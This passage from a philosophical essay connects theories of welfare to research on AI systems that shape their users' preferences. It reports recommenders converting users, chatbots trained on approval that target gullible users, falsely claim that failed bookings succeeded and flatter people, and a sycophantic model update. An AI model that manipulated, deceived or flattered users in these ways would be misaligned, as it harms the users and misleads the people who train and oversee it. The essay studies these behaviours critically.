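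The puzzle arises only for people who think something besides welfare matters. If bliss adds 10 points to each person's welfare, a hedonist scores leaving Ann alone at 5 × 10 = +50 and drugging her at +10. The hedonist therefore leaves Ann alone, but only because stopping the man would deprive five people of bliss. If the hedonist could drug Ann and also let the man proceed, they would prefer that, at +60.

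Now suppose we subtract 20 points from the value of the outcome for each forced drugging. Leaving Ann alone scores 5 × (10 − 20) = −50, and drugging her scores 10 − 20 = −10. So if we treat violations as bad outcomes, drugging Ann is the better choice.

Giving extra weight to our own violations would protect Ann only if the man were about to drug few enough people. If drugging Ann ourselves counted six times as heavily, it would score 10 − 120 = −110, and we should leave her alone. But if the man were about to drug twelve people, standing by would score −120, and we should drug her. Requiring each person to minimize their own violations doesn't solve the problem either. If we had set up the five treatments ourselves last week and could cancel them only by drugging Ann, drugging her would leave us with one violation instead of five.

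In the 1974 book that contains the experience machine, Nozick called the view that we should minimise rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". He thought rights instead limit what each of us may do in pursuing any goal, including the goal of minimising violations. The appeal to authority helps explain why. The decision about Ann's mind belongs to Ann, and the danger to the five doesn't transfer it to them or to you. If her claim to decide lapsed whenever drugging her would protect enough other people, she would have no veto.

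The obvious objection is that a rule of minimising violations would make everyone safer. If the six people didn't know which of them would be Ann, each would have a one in six chance of being drugged under that rule, compared with five in six under the constraint, so they would have good reason to choose the rule. If they had agreed to it beforehand, drugging Ann might be permissible because she would have given prior approval, although Sun would still let her withdraw it. Without such an agreement, you would be relying on consent that Ann never gave. That answer is reasonable, but it is hard to accept if the man is about to drug a million people. Many people who believe in constraints accept that they can be overridden at some point, but nobody has a very good account of where that point is.

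### Error, trust and precedent

Welfarists can reach many of the same conclusions without believing in constraints. They usually give three reasons to respect refusals.

The first is that Jeremy may be wrong about what is good for you, and you probably know more about it than he does. Suppose his fantasies would add 10 points to your welfare if he is right and subtract 30 if he is wrong. The expected gain is then positive only if he is more than 75% likely to be right. If he is right 70% of the time, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2.

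The second is trust, because people who expect others to respect a refusal can sleep soundly in a shared house and tell their doctors the truth. The third is precedent, because a rule that permits well-judged interference will also encourage people with bad judgement or bad motives. A welfarist can therefore think that Jeremy should follow a firm rule against treating people who refuse, even if breaking it would occasionally do good.

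These reasons are strong in ordinary life, but they depend on facts that could change. Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, draws on behavioural economics and social psychology to argue that people often choose badly by the standard of their own goals. When they do, the argument from error can favour interference. If Jeremy were right 95% of the time, the average result would be 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = +8, and a welfarist could object only by appealing to trust and precedent.

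Those reasons could fail as well. If nobody discovers what Jeremy does, he damages no one's trust and sets no public precedent. If people discover it but he can make them glad, they may trust him more. If he treats everyone at once, nobody is left untreated to be alarmed or to follow his example. The indirect case for respecting refusals is therefore weakest against someone who is rarely wrong about what people will enjoy, can make them approve and acts on a large scale.

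## A recommender that can change its user's preferences

A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or article for each user, can change what people want without anyone planning it, because people may be easier to please once their preferences have changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

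They begin with a woman called Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If its developers rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her satisfaction is real, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

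### Adding a state of mind

Engineers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a given number of steps, called the horizon. For a recommender, the situation might be what the user has watched so far, the action the next video to recommend, and the score 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

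The reward function in an ordinary Markov decision process never changes. Carroll and colleagues add to this model the person's *cognitive state*, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she scores what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the cognitive state as well as the outside world. The scores are those that the best available method for learning people's evaluations would produce if applied to her in that state. They therefore mix her preferences with her moods and mistakes, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will fully learn to separate these.

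The same step can now have two scores, so somebody has to decide which one to use. Treating the person's cognitive state as one more fact about the situation doesn't remove this choice, because the natural way to do that scores each step by the standards the person has at that step, which is already a controversial answer. Once somebody has made this difficult choice, an engineer can turn the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process and solve it by standard methods.

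### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories. At every step, the recommender can either show him some or do nothing. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original standards at the next step, even if he had become a conspiracy theorist.

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
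| Score by Bob's original standards | −100 | +10 |
| Score by his new standards | +100 | −100 |

The original Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once converted, Bob wants the AI always to show it, even if he goes back to his old self, so no policy is best by both sets of standards.

One way to choose is to score each step by the standards Bob has when the AI acts, which the paper calls *real-time reward*. The original Bob scores the first conspiracy video at −100, but by the second video he is a conspiracy theorist and scores that one at +100. *Final reward* instead scores every step by the standards he has at the end, and *initial reward* uses the standards he had at the start.

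| Horizon | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob: real-time reward | AI influences Bob: final reward | AI influences Bob: initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | +10 | −100 | +100 | −100 |
| 2 steps | +20 | 0 | +200 | −200 |
| 3 steps | +30 | +100 | +300 | −300 |

Under real-time reward, the AI should leave Bob alone if it has one or two steps. With three or more, it should convert him immediately and keep him converted. Over ten steps, converting him scores +800 and leaving him alone scores +100. Real-time reward has some appeal because it scores each step by the preferences of the only Bob who exists at that step. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which finds the actions with the highest total reward by trial and error, come close to maximising real-time reward, since a click reflects what the user wants at the time.

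Final reward favours conversion even with a single step. If the AI shows Bob a conspiracy video, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and, looking back, scores the step +100. If the AI does nothing, Bob keeps his original views and scores the step +10. The original Bob would have scored the video −100, but that score isn't counted because Bob is asked only after he has changed. The reason for asking people at the end is that they often judge better in hindsight, but here the video produced Bob's approval.

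Initial reward protects the original Bob, but it would not protect him if he had started as a conspiracy theorist. The AI would then keep feeding him theories, and if he lost interest, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if the AI has kept him in this state, he will probably say he wants to stay in it.

Initial reward doesn't even guarantee that the AI leaves the user's original standards in place. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that scores every step by this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

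### Five more objectives

The paper compares eight objectives in all.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | What the AI does with Bob | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By his standards at each step | Converts him if it has three steps or more | Rewards moving people into states where they give high scores |
| Final reward | By his standards at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores everything he thought earlier |
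| Initial reward | By his standards at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one | Lock-in, and possible misery for his later self |
| Natural shifts reward | By the standards he would have had at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Follows bad natural changes and can't aim to improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | By his standards at each step, allowing only policies that don't alter how those standards develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out welcome changes too |
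| Myopic reward | By his present standards, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone, but keeps feeding him if he is already a conspiracy theorist | Misses later harm, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of standards that the designer picks | Whatever that set favours | Somebody has to pick, and the AI may still push him away from the standards picked |
| ParetoUD | By every set of standards he could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Leaves him alone | May permit only inaction |

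If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, natural shifts reward leads to a better outcome for him than initial reward does. Without the AI, he would return to his original standards after one step, so a recommender that maximizes natural shifts reward shows him one more video, which he scores at +100, and then stops.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, the unanimity test in the table. A policy must pass that test, and ParetoUD also excludes any policy that could be improved by one set of standards without becoming worse by another. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook Taylor would become prefers cooking, and the teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career, but ParetoUD can't help it choose between them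 because it doesn't compare the size of one self's gain with another's.

Bob's two selves disagree about the conspiracy videos, so only inaction passes the test. The original Bob gets his highest possible score when the AI does nothing, and any conspiracy video would lower it. The test can also forbid things that no actual Bob would mind. Suppose the AI could show him gardening videos, which leave his standards unchanged and which he scores at +30. If the conspiracy theorist he might have become would score them at −150, below the −100 he gives to inaction, the AI may not show them, even if it never intends to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A more persuasive AI can bring about more versions of Bob, and the test forbids an action if any one of them scores it below inaction.

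### Whether Bob's scores can be added

Some people defend real-time reward by saying the example is badly made. If becoming a conspiracy theorist were so terrible for Bob, he would have scored it much lower than −100, and the total would have counted against it.

The paper's reply is that this invites Bob's selves to vote strategically. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores +100. To prevent the conversion, the original Bob would have to lower his score for the first video to −801, which would bring the total for influencing him to −801 + 900 = +99. The converted Bob could reverse the result by raising his own score from 100 to 101, for a total of −801 + 909 = +108. The original Bob could then lower his score again, and so on without end. The converted Bob has a large advantage because he votes nine times and the original Bob votes once.

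Real-time reward also requires that scores from different times can meaningfully be added, and that +100 from one self can offset −100 from another. Parfit's example of fifty superb years casts doubt on the adding. The comparison between selves is at least as doubtful when the scores come from clicks or ratings, because a person may use the scale differently after a change. These problems make +800 weak evidence that converting Bob would be good for him, though they don't prove that it would be bad.

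### Longer and shorter horizons

An AI that maximises real-time reward over only two steps does not change Bob's preferences, which suggests that designers could protect people by making an AI plan only a short way ahead. The paper's main theorem partly supports this idea. Suppose the AI can permanently change a person from one set of standards to another, and the results of its actions are not random. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, then every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon makes the change.

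The reason is that changing someone causes a limited loss, but the gain continues forever. Suppose a change loses 10,000 points through distress and then raises every later score by 1. The gains make up for the loss after 10,000 steps, which a system that makes a hundred recommendations a day would reach in 100 days. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he changes back when the AI stops, but his case works the same way. The first video scores 110 points less than inaction and each later one scores 90 more, so the AI's total passes that of inaction on the third step.

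The theorem concerns the best possible policy, which a real system may never find. Carroll and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether today's recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

A short horizon can also cause harm. Clickbait wins a click now but makes users distrust later recommendations. An AI that plans only one step ahead always chooses it, while one that plans further ahead can take the later loss into account. The authors say avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to account for the harm from clickbait might also be long enough for the system to learn that it can make people addicted. In one case constructed in the paper, influencing the user is the best policy at every horizon from 6 to 15 steps and at no other.

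It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, according to the paper, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. Such a system picks only one video at a time, but if engineers keep retraining its predictions on what users did after earlier recommendations, and the predictions become accurate enough, it approaches the policy that a long-term planner would choose. Real recommenders are messier, and the paper leaves open how much that weakens the effect.

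### What counts as doing nothing

Several of the eight objectives depend on what would have happened without the AI. In the model, an AI influences a person if her standards develop differently than they would have if the AI had always done nothing. This definition covers accidental as well as deliberate influence, so even an AI that acts at random can influence people.

In Bob's story, the AI can choose to do nothing, but a real recommender has to show something, and any order of items draws attention to some and away from others. For the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would probably show it by default, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If they had counted clickbait as inaction, showing news would have counted as influence.

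Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral, and that even asking people what they want helps to form the answer. In an experiment they cite, people were more favourable to a medical treatment when they heard its results as survival rates rather than death rates. If that is typical, Bob's "original standards" partly depend on how somebody asked him about them.

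There is also no particular reason to think the inaction baseline is good for people. Suppose Bob's cousin will turn him into a conspiracy theorist next month. Natural shifts reward then uses the conspiracy theorist's standards from next month on, even if the AI could easily prevent the change. The baseline is still useful for working out what an AI caused, but it isn't enough to determine whether the AI should have caused it.

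### The same numbers and a personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues also give an example of a more welcome change. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores them at +100 and −100 respectively.

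These are exactly Bob's scores, and the AI's actions have the same effects. Any rule based only on this mathematical structure must therefore treat the two people alike. Under real-time reward, the AI gets Diana off the sofa and turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while under ParetoUD it leaves both as they are. Someone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone can't get both results from any one of these formulas without adding information about which self to trust.

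Perhaps the problem is an incomplete description rather than the formula. Diana may want to be someone who exercises even while she resents the nudge, and Bob may strongly want not to be gullible. These are like the hidden desires that Yu found in the story of Faith the pilot. The paper concedes that its model has no explicit place for preferences about which preferences to have. It also says that designers are unlikely ever to elicit everything relevant, which is plausible for a general-purpose system that deals with a user's hobbies, politics and health. For a fitness app, though, it might be enough to ask Diana, while she is calm, whether she wants nudges the next day.

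Kanwal and Tran would add more of this structure to the model. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, which a person can hold at the same time and which can conflict. On this view, the tired Diana already has some of the energetic Diana's preferences. Kanwal and Tran also want designers to govern how an AI affects people's preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes rest on good information and leave people more capable. Diana's change would presumably meet these conditions, while Bob's conversion would fail because it rests on bad information. But the proposal again raises the question of which self does the reflecting, since the converted Bob may reflect at length and endorse every step.

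*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies how a system can infer the changing weights that people give to competing objectives as circumstances shift. A recommender with this ability might detect sooner that Bob's preferences had changed, but it would still have to choose between serving his new preferences and trying to restore his old ones. Carroll and colleagues already assume that the AI knows all his scores, so their conclusions don't depend on poor measurement.

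### Pleasure instead of conspiracies

Suppose the AI offers Bob intense pleasure, which he doesn't want until he has had some. If he gives this treatment the same scores as the conspiracy theories, all eight results stay the same. The results may seem more acceptable because there is no false belief to object to, but the calculation doesn't include whether Bob's beliefs are true.

The results change if the scores measure how each step feels rather than what Bob thinks of it. Pleasure feels good to the original Bob too, even though he disliked the idea. Suppose he scores a dose at +50 and an ordinary evening at +10, while the converted Bob still gets +100 from a dose and −100 from going without. Real-time reward now favours the treatment from the first step, as do initial, final, myopic and natural shifts reward. The treatment scores higher than inaction by both the original and the converted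 Bob's standards, so it passes the unanimity test, and it no longer matters whose standards a designer privileges. Only constrained real-time reward still rules it out, because the treatment would change what Bob wants.

A hedonist can say that the disagreement between Bob's selves was never about his welfare. A preference theorist can answer that the disagreement remains, because the original Bob still doesn't want the treatment, and that the new scores don't record it.

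In a clearer example from the paper, an AI can put a person into a state in which she scores everything higher. In her original state she scores inaction at 5 and the intervention at 0. In the altered state she scores inaction at 25 and the intervention at 20. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 15, but intervening twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours intervening, even though she prefers inaction in both states.

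Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect what both selves agree on. That seems right if the scores are ratings, because the person may just have started giving higher marks. If the scores measure pleasure, her life feels 20 points better at each step, and a hedonist can reasonably count that as a large benefit. Initial reward can't count this benefit because it uses her original scores throughout, and ParetoUD can't count it either.

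Under final reward, the best policy is to leave her alone for two steps and intervene on the third, just before she gives her judgement. The AI then changes almost nothing about her life except her opinion of it, but by her altered standards the three steps score 25 + 25 + 20 = 70.

### Objectives and theories of welfare

Matching these objectives with theories of welfare is a matter of interpretation, and none of the matches is exact.

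Real-time reward resembles hedonism if the scores measure pleasure, and it resembles a concurrentist preference theory if they measure how well people are getting what they want while they want it. It doesn't resemble hedonism if the scores come from clicks, because people can click on something they want but don't enjoy, just as patients with electrodes can press a button for stimulation they don't enjoy.

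Initial reward starts out like presentism, which counts only the preferences that exist at the time of the choice. But once Bob has new preferences, presentists go by those, while initial reward keeps to the old ones. The paper describes a variant closer to presentism, in which the AI replans at every step by the person's current standards. Under this variant, the AI pushes the ambitious Derek into poetry and stops once he hates it.

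Natural shifts reward is close to the necessitarian view, which counts the preferences that will exist whatever we choose. Unlike that view, it counts preferences that would exist if the AI did nothing, even when the AI could prevent them. It would therefore give the AI no reason to warn Arneson before he swallows his pill by mistake.

Final reward resembles actualism in judging an outcome by preferences that exist in it, but it uses only Bob's last preferences, while an actualist can also count the ones he had before he changed. Privileged reward could express an objective list theory if the designer chose standards that score friendship and knowledge highly. The designer would then face the list theorist's problem of justifying that choice.

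None of the eight corresponds to antifrustrationism, but counting every positive score as 0 gives one that does. Converting Bob then scores −100 for the first step and 0 for each later one, while leaving him alone scores 0 throughout, so the AI should leave him alone at any horizon. This protection depends on where zero is set. Adding 100 to all of Bob's scores wouldn't change which option scores higher on real-time reward, but it would leave no negative scores, and converting him would tie with leaving him alone. Bob would also lose the protection if the AI found a way to convert him that he didn't mind.

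Constrained real-time reward looks like a moral constraint against changing people. Most such constraints allow changes that the person has agreed to, but this one forbids a change even if Diana asked for it. An engineer could fix this by recording her agreement as part of the situation, so that a nudge she requested counts as a different action from one she didn't. The engineer would then have to decide how long her agreement lasts and whether the tired Diana can withdraw it.

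## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

In the story of Bob and the recommender, the AI knows exactly how Bob scores every step. Developers of real chatbots have to rely on what people report, often by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Several studies bear on whether training on such reports already leads to pleasant exchanges that people approve of but that leave them worse off. The studies measured feelings, ratings, intentions and beliefs, and whether a change in one of these is a loss depends on the theory of welfare.

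### How ratings reward flattery

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text and then adjust how it replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method. People judge the model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the first model to write replies that the second scores highly. Newer methods also use text generated from written rules, but human feedback is still central.

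This process can turn a slight preference among raters into uniform behavior by the chatbot. Suppose a user describes a plan to quit her job, and 55 of 100 raters prefer a reply that praises the plan over one that points out its risks. The second model learns to give praise a slightly higher score. If nothing else restrains the chatbot, it scores highest by praising every such plan, including those of people who would have preferred the warning. In practice, developers limit how far this training can change a model and combine several signals, so the effect is usually weaker.

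Researchers call the result sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter people even when this makes replies less accurate. Raters mostly judge a reply just after reading it, so their ratings resemble the real-time reward that converted Bob.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in May that the updated model flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

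Before the release, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' reactions. It therefore used people's approval both to train the model and to check the training, and such a check is bound to miss a model whose fault is that it pleases people too much. OpenAI didn't establish how much the clicks contributed, or whether the update made anyone's life worse.

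### Training on simulated users

Six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what might happen if developers trained a chatbot only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Testing on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so they used other language models to play the users. They started with a small model that already had safety training, collected simulated ratings of its replies, retrained it on them, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

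In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training. In another version, most users were independent and rewarded good advice, but a gullible minority rewarded support for their harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the information it had about them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else good advice.

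A chatbot can get a higher approval score by treating gullible users differently. Suppose each pleased user adds 1 to the score and each displeased user subtracts 1. With 98 independent users and 2 gullible ones, a chatbot that gives everyone good advice pleases only the independent users and scores 98 − 2 = 96. One that tells the two groups apart and pleases both scores 100. This is possible when a chatbot's own users rate it, because it has information about the person giving the rating. It usually has none about a paid rater, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average.

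In another setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Any theory of welfare can eventually count this as a loss. On a preference theory, the loss starts right away because the user wants a ticket and doesn't have one, while on hedonism it starts when the user gets to the airport, finds out and is upset. The rating misses the loss only because the user gives it before finding out.

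Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to condemn, because a user who no longer wants to go has no unmet wish for a ticket. An antifrustrationist who thinks vanished preferences stop counting would have to say that talking her out of the trip was as good for her as booking it.

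Mixing safety examples into the training didn't help much either, even when they made up three quarters of the data, although it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. The harmful behaviour arose even in conversations of one or two steps, so it didn't depend on planning far ahead. Longer conversations of up to ten steps made training unstable without making the behaviour much worse.

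The simulated users are the main weakness of these experiments. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic, and they chose feedback that rewarded manipulation. The experiments show that a model trained in a common way will learn to find and exploit such feedback if it exists, but they don't show how many real users would give it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments with real people show that they rate flattery highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the author of every post, but the models took the author's side 51% of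 the time on average.

They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not to.

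| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher with flattery | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. In the live chat, flattery made people more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends, by about half a point.

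People who got flattering advice also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that these people rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. The difference is small, but the example of the 55 raters suggests that training can amplify it.

It is less clear that the flattery made these people worse off. The experiments measured people's intentions right after they read or chatted, not whether they later apologised or lost a friend. They also compared flattery with less flattering advice rather than with no chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, and a person who has done nothing wrong may be better off not apologising.

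A hedonist would need to know what happened next. A quarrel that drags on for months could easily outweigh a pleasant chat, but if the friendship was making the person miserable, it could be a relief to let it end. Preference theorists have a more immediate complaint when users wanted an outside opinion on whether they had behaved badly, because the chatbot left them thinking they had found out. This resembles Parfit's case of friends who lie about what they think of you, except that these users asked for the truth. The complaint doesn't apply to users who only wanted reassurance, since they got it.

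On an objective-list theory, it is bad for people to misunderstand how they treat others, even if they never suffer for it. But the most obvious harm may be to the other person in the dispute, who is less likely to get an apology. That harm would make the flattery worse overall, but it would not show that the flattery was bad for the user. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering chatbots mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain why an apology was less likely.

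### Influence that ratings do not register

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a form of influence that, unlike flattery, may barely affect how people rate a chatbot. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, without changing the evidence or the recommended ranking.

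This framing raised the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%, and roughly doubled the odds of a greater shift towards the AI's choice. It had no detectable effect on how they rated the AI's correctness, trustworthiness or likeability, or on whether they would use it again. But they noticed the personalisation and reported feeling more influenced.

The study suggests that users' ratings of a chatbot are a poor way to detect advice that doesn't serve them. If the assigned ranking had suited the seller of the stocks better than the buyer, the same ratings would have given developers little reason to suspect it. The study didn't measure welfare, though, because the researchers chose stocks that investors could reasonably rank in any order.

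### Four weeks with a chatbot

All of these experiments were brief. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer one, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

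*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. An earlier version reported some effects of the conditions, but the revised abstract does not uphold them. The revised abstract reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more or were more drawn to it as company also tended to depend on it more.

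The null result is evidence against the idea that an engaging voice or personal conversation is enough to harm the average user within a month. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes doesn't show that the chatbot caused them, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use and lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often.

In the March 2025 version by Fang, Liu and colleagues, participants' loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks. This is weak evidence of a benefit, for much the same reason that heavy use is weak evidence of harm. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so nobody knows how much their loneliness would have fallen without it. People who join a study when they feel lonely often feel better a month later anyway.

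Theories of welfare treat the four outcomes differently. Loneliness is unpleasant, so a hedonist counts it directly. Time with real people matters to a hedonist only through the feelings it brings, but most objective-list theorists value friendship for its own sake. The theories would disagree about a man who felt less lonely because of a chatbot and therefore stopped seeing his friends. A hedonist might call that an improvement, while a list theorist would say he had lost something important and might suspect him of an adaptive preference. The trial didn't find that pattern among its heavy users, who did worse on both loneliness and time with real people.

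Emotional dependence is harder to classify, because it resembles Parfit's addictive drug. Someone may wake every day wanting to talk to the chatbot, which is nearly always available. To find out whether this is a loss for her under a global theory, researchers would have to ask whether she minds being dependent, as well as how dependent she is.

### A week of real conversations

The largest of these studies examined ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had another version of Claude classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

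They looked for exchanges that could *disempower* a user, meaning lead her to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really hers, or act in ways that don't fit her values. Changing her behaviour or letting her rely on a machine doesn't count by itself. A person who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS, for example, hasn't been disempowered in this sense.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

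The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one. The rates therefore give only a rough idea of the size of the problem.

The researchers also looked at a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those flagged as moderate or severe got thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Users may approve of these exchanges partly because they like handing decisions over. If they would still want to do so after thinking about it, a preference theorist has no obvious reason to call it a loss.

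Influence over beliefs can also help people. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which personalised conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. This can count as a benefit under most theories of welfare, since people with accurate beliefs are usually better at getting what they want.

### Users who regret it and users who never do

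Some conversations showed that harm had followed. In about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%), Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and felt awful about it, often complaining that "it wasn't me". Some of these messages led to rejection or made a conflict worse.

Preference theorists can easily condemn these exchanges. The users wanted to speak for themselves or to save a relationship, and they judged the result by standards that the chatbot hadn't changed. Hedonists can point to the distress. Even the people who liked the draft at first came to disapprove of it, so a rating taken a day later might have revealed the problem.

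About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief and, often, acted on it. Some users became convinced that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. People ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and lost money, but most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. Asking these users to rate the conversations later would not help, because they might well be just as grateful the next day.

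The two groups differ partly because of how the researchers searched. They identified actions against a user's values by looking for regret or resentment, so the cases they found were bound to include regret. For false beliefs, they could also look for actions based on the belief. Someone who sent a message drafted by Claude and never minded wouldn't appear in the group who acted against their values.

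Sharma and colleagues say they chose their three kinds of disempowerment because each can lead to actions that people might later regret. That reason is hard to apply to the larger group, since most of its members don't regret what they did. On a preference theory, however, people can be worse off without regretting anything. A man who thinks his family is spying on him may still want to be close to them and to keep his savings, and acting on the belief frustrates both wishes whether or not he sees why.

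A false belief is harder to condemn when it has no bad consequences. In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who said they were prophets or divine beings. Suppose one of these users is delighted, keeps his job and friends, and never finds out he is wrong. The theories disagree about him as they do about the man whose friends secretly lie to him. For a preference theorist, the answer depends on whether he wants to *be* a prophet or only to feel like one.

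The hardest case is a user who adopts the chatbot's values and is glad of it. Sharma and colleagues detected no actual cases of distorted value judgements, but they don't take this as evidence that none occurred, since their method depended on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. A user whose standards had changed completely would see no harm to report. She would give the same thumbs-up as a satisfied user, even though the chatbot had produced her approval.

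Researchers could learn more by asking people what they care about before they start using a chatbot and again a year later, and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't use one. This would show whether the chatbot had changed their values, but not whether the change was bad for them.

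## What written aims for AI systems have to settle

If researchers followed chatbot users for a year and found that the users' values had changed, the developer would still have to decide whether to count the change as a success. Developers settle such questions, knowingly or not, in a *value specification*, which is the reward function, training signal or written document that determines what an AI aims at.

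Several people and companies have published proposals for what a value specification should contain. Four of the earlier cases make a good test of these proposals if we suppose that an AI would supply the pleasure in each: the willing user of the experience machine, the pill that Arneson doesn't want, the contented citizens of *Brave New World*, and the fantasies that Jeremy gives you without asking.

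### Starting from what people want

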